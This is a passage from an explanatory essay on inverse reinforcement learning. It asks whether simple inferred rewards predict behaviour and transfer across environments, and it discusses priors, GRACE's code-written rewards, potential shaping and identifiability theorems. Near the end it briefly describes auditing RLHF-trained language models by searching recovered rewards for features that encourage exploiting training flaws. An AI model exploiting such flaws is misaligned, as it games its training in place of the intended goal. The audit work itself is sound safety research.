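Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that a fitting reward must meet. In every state, the agent's action must lead to a next state that is at least as valuable, on average, as the one any other action would lead to. We can call the difference in value a gap. With zero reward, all gaps are zero. Ng and Russell therefore looked for rewards with large gaps, which make the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the problem is to maximize

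(sum of all gaps) − λ × (sum of the absolute values of all rewards),

where no gap may be negative and no reward may exceed a fixed limit. Without the limit, we could make the gaps as large as we liked by multiplying every reward by the same number. The penalty, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favors rewards that are nonzero in only a few states, and a larger λ gives a simpler reward.

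Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered from left to right, and the agent always steps right. If it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. Let the discount factor be ½ and let every reward lie between −1 and 1. Each cell's value is its own reward plus half the value of the next cell, except that cell 5 is worth twice its reward because the agent stays there. When we add up the five gaps, most terms cancel and leave twice the difference between the values of cells 5 and 1:

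3.75 R₅ − 2 R₁ − R₂ − 0.5 R₃ − 0.25 R₄.

A cell keeps its reward if the absolute value of the reward's coefficient is larger than λ. Otherwise, the penalty for the reward is larger than what the reward adds to the gaps.

| λ | Rewards of cells 1 to 5 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −1, −1, −1, 0, 1 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 | 6.75 |
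| 1 to 2 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5.75 |
| 2 to 3.75 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3.75 |
| Above 3.75 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

With λ between 2 and 3.75, we get the answer most people would call simple, that the agent wants to be at the right-hand end. If λ is any larger, the penalty brings back the zero reward that the gaps were supposed to exclude. Every row except the zero reward makes "always step right" the only optimal policy, so we can't work out which λ to use from the agent's behavior.

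The first and fifth rows also describe the same preferences. Doubling the rewards in the fifth row and subtracting 1 from each gives the first row, and neither change affects what the agent prefers in a task that never ends. But the sum of absolute rewards is 5 in the first row and 1 in the fifth. Rows two to four describe different preferences, which take longer to state because these rows have three kinds of cell instead of two. So as λ rises from zero, the penalty first makes the goal more complicated.

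### Penalties as priors

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty with a prior over rewards. They assume the agent is noisily rational and use Bayes' theorem to find the probability of each reward function given the agent's actions. Their Laplacian prior gives a reward of r in any state a density proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), where σ sets the width of the distribution. The logarithm of the prior over all states is a constant minus 1/(2σ) times the sum of the absolute rewards, so a narrow prior (small σ) acts like a large λ. They prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the most probable reward function under this prior if the agent's policy is optimal and fully known.

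They suggest other priors for other problems:

- A uniform prior expresses no preference among rewards within a given range.
- A Gaussian prior favors small rewards. It corresponds to a penalty on the sum of squares, which shrinks rewards without removing them. In the corridor, a penalty of twice the sum of squares gives rewards of about −0.5, −0.25, −0.13, −0.06 and 0.94, so all five cells still matter.
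- A Beta prior puts most of its weight near the lowest and highest possible rewards. Ramachandran and Amir intend it for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones. But the formula they give is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones.

All of these priors treat the states as independent and alike, so shuffling the rewards among the states never changes a reward function's probability. This would let us turn Alex Turner's counts of reshuffled reward functions into probabilities, which we can't do with a simplicity prior.

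Ramachandran and Amir also describe a prior that takes patterns into account, the Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets and links the rewards of neighboring states. In an adventure game, for example, a state might record where the player is, whether she has the key and whether a door is locked. Once she has the treasure, the lock hardly matters, so states that differ only in whether the door is locked should have similar rewards.

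### Whether the priors help

In Ramachandran and Amir's tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered the rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's and led to better policies. But it used a uniform prior, so a preference for simple rewards can't explain the improvement.

Choi and Kim provide better evidence about the prior itself. They tested the same method with a uniform and a Gaussian prior in six kinds of grid world, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. The Gaussian prior gave more accurate rewards in all six, and policies closer to the expert's in five. In the largest case, with 1,024 separate rewards to learn, it reduced the shortfall in the policy's value from 2.17 to 0.87. However, Choi and Kim drew the true rewards from the same Gaussian distribution, so their result shows that a correct prior helps, but not that real agents have small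 rewards.

An accurate reward function also doesn't guarantee good behavior. In the smallest grid world, one older method inferred rewards within 0.85 of the true ones by the usual measure of distance, but its policy lost 10.74 in value. Another method's rewards were more than four times as far from the true ones, yet its policy lost only 0.15.

The result also depends on how we summarize the posterior distribution. A Laplacian prior has its highest density at zero, but it assigns zero probability to a reward being exactly zero. We get the exact zeros in the table only by picking the reward function with the highest posterior density. If we average over the posterior instead, nearly every state will have a nonzero reward.

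Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average reward, because they can prove that its best policy has the lowest expected loss. Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward. In one of their examples, an agent in a row of five states can either try to move right, which works 60% of the time, or go straight back to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, and the agent always tries to move right. Even with a prior centered on the true rewards, the best policy for the average reward was to stay at the left end, while the best policy for the most probable reward was to move right.

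The two results are compatible. The average includes reward functions under which the agent's choices were mistakes, which is reasonable if we think the agent makes mistakes that often. If we are sure it doesn't, we should change the assumption about mistakes as well as the summary.

### Small rewards, few rewards and short programs

None of these penalties is the same as description length. Suppose a robot moves around a 10-by-10 floor of tiles colored like a chessboard, and we want to compare three possible reward functions for it. To describe one, we use 8 bits for the size of the reward and then specify which tiles give it. Let's assume our language has 16 patterns, including "white tiles", so naming one takes 4 bits. Any other set of tiles needs its own description.

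| Reward function | Sum of absolute rewards | Tiles with a reward | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every white tile | 50 | 50 | 12 bits |
| 1 on five arbitrary tiles | 5 | 5 | 34 bits |
| 0.01 on an arbitrary half of the tiles | 0.5 | 50 | 104 bits |

Each measure favors a different reward function. The white tiles have the shortest description, the five tiles have the fewest rewards, and the arbitrary half has the smallest total, but only because its rewards are tiny. Requiring the largest reward to be 1 would remove that advantage, but the measures would still disagree about the white tiles and the five tiles. A simplicity prior favors the white tiles by 2²², or about four million to one, while a Laplacian prior with σ = ½ favors the five tiles by e⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ to one.

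The Laplacian prior does so badly here because it ignores the color of the tiles. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of the 100 tiles to reward, and the prior gives them all the same density. This may be harmless if the agent only wants to reach a few places. But if the agent is a robot that cleans the white tiles, we would need a great deal of evidence to overcome the prior.

### Choosing features

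We can give the method a concept of white tiles by describing each state with features and making the reward a weighted sum of those features. If "white" is a feature, the cleaning robot's reward has a single nonzero weight, so a penalty on the weights now favors it. The list of features therefore acts as a description language, and the result depends on which features its author chose.

Abbeel and Ng used features of this kind. For driving, the features might include whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from flight data, then used those preferences to teach a helicopter advanced maneuvers.

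Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy that produces the same average amount of each feature as the expert's driving, so it doesn't need to find the right weights. If the learned policy has as many collisions and spends as much time in the middle lane as the expert, the two get the same reward under every possible weighting of those features. This is useful for imitation, but it doesn't determine what the expert wants. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in that approximation. Leaving out a feature that matters a lot can therefore make performance much worse.

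Some later methods choose the features too. One represents the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs usually give similar outputs. It learns from the demonstrations how much each feature affects the reward, so it ignores irrelevant features. It can also represent rewards that no weighted sum of the features can, such as a preference for a moderate speed. Other methods combine simple features into new ones, such as "white and next to a wall".

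### Goals as formulas

We could go further and put the prior on formulas, so that goals that take fewer steps to build are more probable. Suppose a commuter might want coffee, a bagel, a newspaper or stamps. Half the time, a grammar produces one of these four items, all equally likely. Otherwise it joins two desires, each generated by the same rule, with "and", "or" or "then", also equally likely. "Coffee" has a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits. "Coffee then bagel" and "coffee and bagel" each have a probability of 1/384, or 8.6 bits.

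On her way to work, the commuter passes a bakery, buys coffee at the café beyond it, and walks back for a bagel before continuing to her office. If she wanted coffee and a bagel in either order, she could have bought the bagel first and avoided walking back. The desire "coffee then bagel" explains her route. So does "coffee then bagel, or stamps" if the post office is far away, but that desire takes 14.2 bits to describe, so the prior favors the shorter one by 48 to 1.

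A reward that depends only on where she is couldn't explain the route, because she would have stopped at the bakery the first time she passed it. We would have to add what she is carrying to the state. The formula can specify order directly, much as a utility function over histories can, but the grammar doesn't allow every trivial utility function. It has no terms for her individual steps, so it can't express "do exactly what she did". It also can't express a real desire we forgot to include, such as wanting to chat with the baker.

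### Rewards that language models write

A language model can supply concepts that nobody thought to list. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a Python program. They argue that code is a good format because rewards are often far simpler to express than the policies that maximize them. The method works as follows:

1. Show the model some of an expert's demonstrations and ask for programs that give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to others, such as those a random agent visits.
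2. Measure how well each program separates the two groups. Show the model a program, usually one of the better ones, along with states it scores wrongly, and ask for an improved version.
3. Keep the best programs and repeat, for about 100 rounds.
4. If necessary, train an agent on the best program, add the agent's behavior to the examples that should score low, and search again.

The table gives success rates in BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms, balls, keys and doors. GAIL is an older method that trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behavior from other behavior. It had 2,000 demonstrations per task, while GRACE had eight.

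| Task | Trained on the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open a door at a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Many tasks with one reward function | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE can do better than the true reward because its programs often reward progress toward the goal, whereas the true reward comes only at the end. Its poor result with the matching door is harder to dismiss, because Sapora and colleagues invented that task so that the language model couldn't have seen it before.

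GRACE doesn't penalize long programs. Sapora and colleagues think that writing rewards as code already discourages overfitting, and that the language model's prior knowledge guides the search. In effect, the prior favors whatever programs the model tends to write. The programs can become longer as they improve. In one example, an early version gave full reward to an agent next to its target, and a later version added code to check that the agent was facing it.

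Program length can be a poor guide to how complicated a goal is. GRACE's reward for setting a timer on a phone runs to about 200 lines, although the goal is only that the timer show the requested time. Much of the code reads the phone's screen. The program also gives 0.2 points for opening the right tab and up to 0.7 for entering correct digits, compared with 100 for success. This partial credit makes training easier, but it isn't part of what the user wants.

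Some programs hardly describe a goal. For a simulated hopping robot, GRACE produced a reward that scores separate numbers in the robot's state, based on what the expert's states usually looked like. For example, it gives points when the sixth number is positive. Its comments describe a bonus when either of the first two numbers is negative, but the code subtracts points instead. Such a reward is closer to the trivial utility function than to "move forward". Even so, agents trained on GRACE's rewards for this task scored about 97% as well as agents trained on the true reward. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues avoided the problem by treating only the last state of each demonstration as a good example, which directed the method toward rewards based on an outcome.

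GRACE can also settle on the wrong outcome. In a task where the agent had to open two doors in a particular order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. A length penalty wouldn't have helped, because "both doors are open" is shorter than "both doors are open, and the red one opened first". Sapora and colleagues say the error is easy to fix by adding an example of failure, such as an agent that opens the doors in the wrong order.

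## Whether simple inferred rewards transfer to new environments

If simple goals predict behavior better than simple policies do, a reward inferred from an agent in one environment should help us predict what it does in another, as the target cell did in the maze with the moved wall. In a transfer test, researchers infer a reward, train a new policy on it under different dynamics, and score that policy by the true reward. They can then compare its score with that of a direct copy of the agent's old policy, so this test is the closest thing to a direct test of Demski's claim.

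Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the motive for inferring rewards to an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People adjust their decision rules when a government changes its policies, so we can't predict how they will react to a new tax from a model of their past decisions without knowing what they want.

### Rewards that fit only one environment

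Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a charging room and the right door to a flooded room, and from either room the robot can only return to the hall. It gets a point in the charging room and loses one in the flooded room, so it always goes left. Even if we know that the robot plans perfectly, two quite different rewards explain this:

| | Going left | Going right | Being in the charging room | Being in the flooded room |
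|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Inferred reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Ten trips to the charging room earn 10 points under either reward. But if we swap the two rooms, the true reward sends the robot right, while the inferred reward still sends it left, into the water. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives a more abstract version of this example.

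The two rewards differ by what researchers call potential shaping. We pick any function F of the state and add

g·F(next state) − F(state)

to the reward for each step, where g is the discount factor. Over a whole history, F enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign for every state along the way. Only −F(starting state) is left, and nothing the agent does can change that, so the optimal policies stay the same. (In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to nothing.) In the robot's case g is 1, and F is 0 in the hall, 1 in the charging room and −1 in the flooded room.

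Shaping would still work after the swap if the reward depended on which room came next. The inferred reward fails because it depends on the door rather than the room behind it, so it encodes the old floor plan.

A simplicity prior doesn't help the robot, because the two rewards are about equally long. It might help in a larger environment such as the 10-by-10 maze. There, a reward for making whichever move was best under the old walls has to include the table of moves or the old map, so it takes many more bits to describe than a reward that names the target cell. This difference in length is a good reason to expect short rewards to transfer, but we still need experiments to test whether they do.

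Cao and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains once we know the policy of an agent that maximizes reward plus the entropy of its actions. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy determines only 300, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 are free because we can pick any value for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

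If we set all the values to zero, the reward for an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Training on this reward reproduces the old policy under any dynamics, so the reward is a noisy version of the trivial utility function.

### Limiting rewards to states

Fu and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the current state. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a policy against a classifier:

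1. The classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. Its score for a step is a reward for the current state plus a shaping term, and it learns both.
2. The policy learns to take steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's.
3. After many rounds, we discard the shaping term and keep the reward for states.

They prove that the result matches the true reward up to a constant, and so transfers to any dynamics, under some conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the expert must be optimal in the noisy sense above, and the dynamics must link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same place, or if a chain of such links connects them. (Their proof for the full method also assumes that the environment is deterministic.)

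The hall doesn't meet the condition on links. The robot can reach both rooms from the hall, which links the rooms to each other, but nothing links them to the hall. A reward of 2 in the hall, −1 in the charging room and −3 in the flooded room therefore also explains the robot's behavior, since a round trip still earns 1 or −1. This reward still works when the rooms are swapped. But if we then allow the robot to wait, maximizing this reward will make it stand in the hall forever, earning 2 per step. Allowing it to wait anywhere during the demonstrations would have linked all three states and exposed the error.

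Cao and colleagues found the theorem imprecise about actions. If an agent has only one available action, its behavior reveals nothing about its reward, even if random transitions can take it from any state to any other. Their exact condition amounts to the same links plus enough different actions to control where the agent goes next.

Fu and colleagues ran two main transfer tests. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. The way around the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run, and then has to move with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. These are the mean scores that Fu and colleagues report over five runs, where higher is better:

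| Policy trained on | Maze | Damaged ant |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| An inferred reward for states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| An inferred reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Nothing new (a copy of the expert's old policy) | −29.9 | −58.8 |

When the inferred reward depended only on the state, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. With the other inferred reward, it didn't move forward at all.

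The middle two rows use the same method and differ in whether the reward may depend on actions, so the reward in one row transferred because it was restricted to states. Its shortness may also have helped, but shortness wasn't enough by itself. Both rewards were weighted sums of the inputs, which is a simple form, and the one that included actions still failed to transfer. We can't tell whether a complicated reward for states would have transferred just as well, because Fu and colleagues report no such comparison.

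But the restriction can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot, the method scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it couldn't. The restriction may also make goals such as never lying impossible to express, just as restricting utility to outcomes might.

A more basic problem with treating the ant as evidence for Demski's claim is that the scores measure how well a newly trained policy performs, not how well we can predict the original expert. The expert was a network trained on an ant with four working legs. Without further training, it would probably do about as badly in the damaged body as its copy did, so the copy would be the better predictor. The inferred reward is the better predictor only for an agent that adapts to its new body.

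Later work doesn't always need the restriction. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, let the reward depend on actions, but first convert states and actions into a representation that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. They report better transfer than earlier methods on four simulated robot tasks. Their method comes closer to testing simplicity because it removes details of the old environment from the reward. But it penalizes only information about the dynamics, so a very long reward function could still pass. It also averages over several classifiers, which may explain part of the improvement.

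### Watching an agent in several environments

We could also have avoided the mistake about the robot by watching it both before and after the swap. A robot that goes left and then right can't be following a reward for going left. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics or have different discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. The environments are too similar for this method if we can shape the reward one way for the first and another way for the second and end up with the same function, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

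We may not need many environments if we can choose them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for an observer who can watch the agent in any environment. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error we accept.

Sometimes a single environment is enough. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies agents with a fixed deadline. In a deterministic world with a fixed starting state, we can always infer from a noisily optimal agent's behavior how much more total reward one history has than another. To divide these totals among individual steps, we need varied enough histories. The robot alternates between the hall and a room, so every history of a given length contains the same number of visits to the hall, and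 we can't work out what a visit is worth. Cao and colleagues' extension of the result implies that if the robot could wait in the hall, a deadline of two steps would be enough, provided we know the value of its final state.

How much ambiguity we need to remove depends on how we will use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares data sources by the changes to the reward that each leaves undetected, and uses of a reward by the changes that each can tolerate. We can't tell from demonstrations whether the robot's reward is for doors or rooms. This is harmless if we only want to train another robot for the same building, but not if we want to train one for a building with a different layout.

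These identification theorems mostly assume that we know the agent's policy exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example of how badly a reward inferred from a finite number of demonstrations can transfer. An agent gets a point whenever it is in state 1 of a two-state world, and we watch it in two environments where its actions have almost no effect on the next state. In theory, the two environments differ enough to determine the reward. But a reward that subtracts a point in state 1 explains the behavior almost equally well, because the agent can barely change how often it is in that state. In a third environment, where its actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward scores about 4.8 points below the best policy, on a scale where getting a point at every step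 scores 10.

A simplicity prior would barely help here, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pairs, but in this case the reward's sign is in doubt even though we know the planner.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. If the environments differ enough, a reward that closely fits both experts will transfer to any dynamics. With a single expert, they can guarantee transfer only when the dynamics change slightly. Neither guarantee requires the reward to have a short description.

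*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how much varied environments help, using randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, either from a single environment or from a set of ten, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the largest shortfall from the best possible score, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" sets, any two environments differ by a similar amount, while in the "unevenly varied" sets, some are near-duplicates and others are unusual.

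| Method | Demonstrations from | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One policy designed to cope with varied dynamics | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward, taking environments in turn | Several environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, choosing the most informative environments | Several environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

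With data from one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than the copied policy. With evenly varied environments, most of the improvement came from the data, since a policy that used no inferred reward also achieved most of it. Inferring a reward made a larger difference with unevenly varied environments, especially when the method selected which ones to learn from.

Short reward descriptions can't explain any of these gains. The reward could depend on actions as well as states, and only a limit on the overall size of the weights favored a brief description. Villin and colleagues also built their expert to be noisily optimal in every environment, so it always adapts. The experiment shows that we can recover a goal from an agent that has one, but not that the agents we meet will have one.

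In a further test with 100 random mazes, the method that chose its environments did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls cut off every goal. An agent that wanders aimlessly in such a maze shows no preference among the cells it can reach, which rules out many rewards that would fit its behavior in a solvable maze.

### Rewards inferred from language models

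Researchers have started to apply these methods to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward based on people's judgments. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a trained model's answers as an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward that separates non-toxic answers from toxic ones by a wide margin. The recovered rewards captured the training objectives, but they weren't unique.

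*IR³* (2026) reconstructs a model's implicit objective to audit it, then searches the recovered reward for features that encourage the model to exploit flaws in its training. The reward is a separate network, which makes it easier to take apart and repair. The paper contrasts this with direct preference optimization, a training method that also implies a reward, but one closely tied to the log-probabilities of the model's own outputs. Such a reward is close to the zero-value solution in Cao and colleagues' theorem, so we may learn nothing from it beyond what the model already does.

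Limiting rewards to states doesn't help with a language model. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The text records every token the model has chosen, like the log of actions in Ofer's objection to Turner, so we can rewrite any reward for choosing a token as a reward for texts that end in it. The condition on links fails as well, because the model can reach a given text from only one shorter text.

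Favoring short rewards may not single out one reward unless the data are varied. In a conversation, the user's replies are part of the environment's dynamics. Suppose every user in the demonstrations calmed down when the model apologized. A reward for apologizing and a reward for calm users would then fit equally well, and both are short. We could distinguish them by giving the model users who get angrier when it apologizes. To support Demski's claim, the inferred reward would have to predict the model's replies to these users better than a second model trained to imitate the first does.

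### How to isolate the effect of shortness

To find out whether shortness helps, we would have to vary it while keeping everything else fixed. Suppose we infer eight rewards for each agent, one for every combination of three choices:

- demonstrations from one environment or from several, with the same total number;
- a reward that depends on states only, or on states and actions;
- a penalty on the length of the program that computes the reward, or no penalty.

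Sapora and colleagues' method for writing rewards as code could supply the programs, with a length penalty added. The environments should be large, because a reward that encodes the old environment's dynamics is noticeably longer only when those dynamics take many bits to describe. Some of the agents should have learned from long or action-dependent rewards. Otherwise the length penalty would be correct by construction, as the Gaussian prior was in Choi and Kim's tests.

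We would then put the original agents into new environments and score each reward by how well it predicts their moves, first without further training and then after they have had time to adapt. We would score a copied policy and a short program for the policy in the same way, with both fitted to the same demonstrations. The most informative case is a reward inferred from one environment and allowed to depend on actions, because only the length penalty could remove the old environment's dynamics from it. If the penalty improves predictions in that case and the resulting reward predicts better than the short policy, then simplicity of goals contributes something beyond simplicity in general. If the penalty helps but the short policy predicts just as well, simplicity in general would explain the improvement, and we would have no reason to mention goals.
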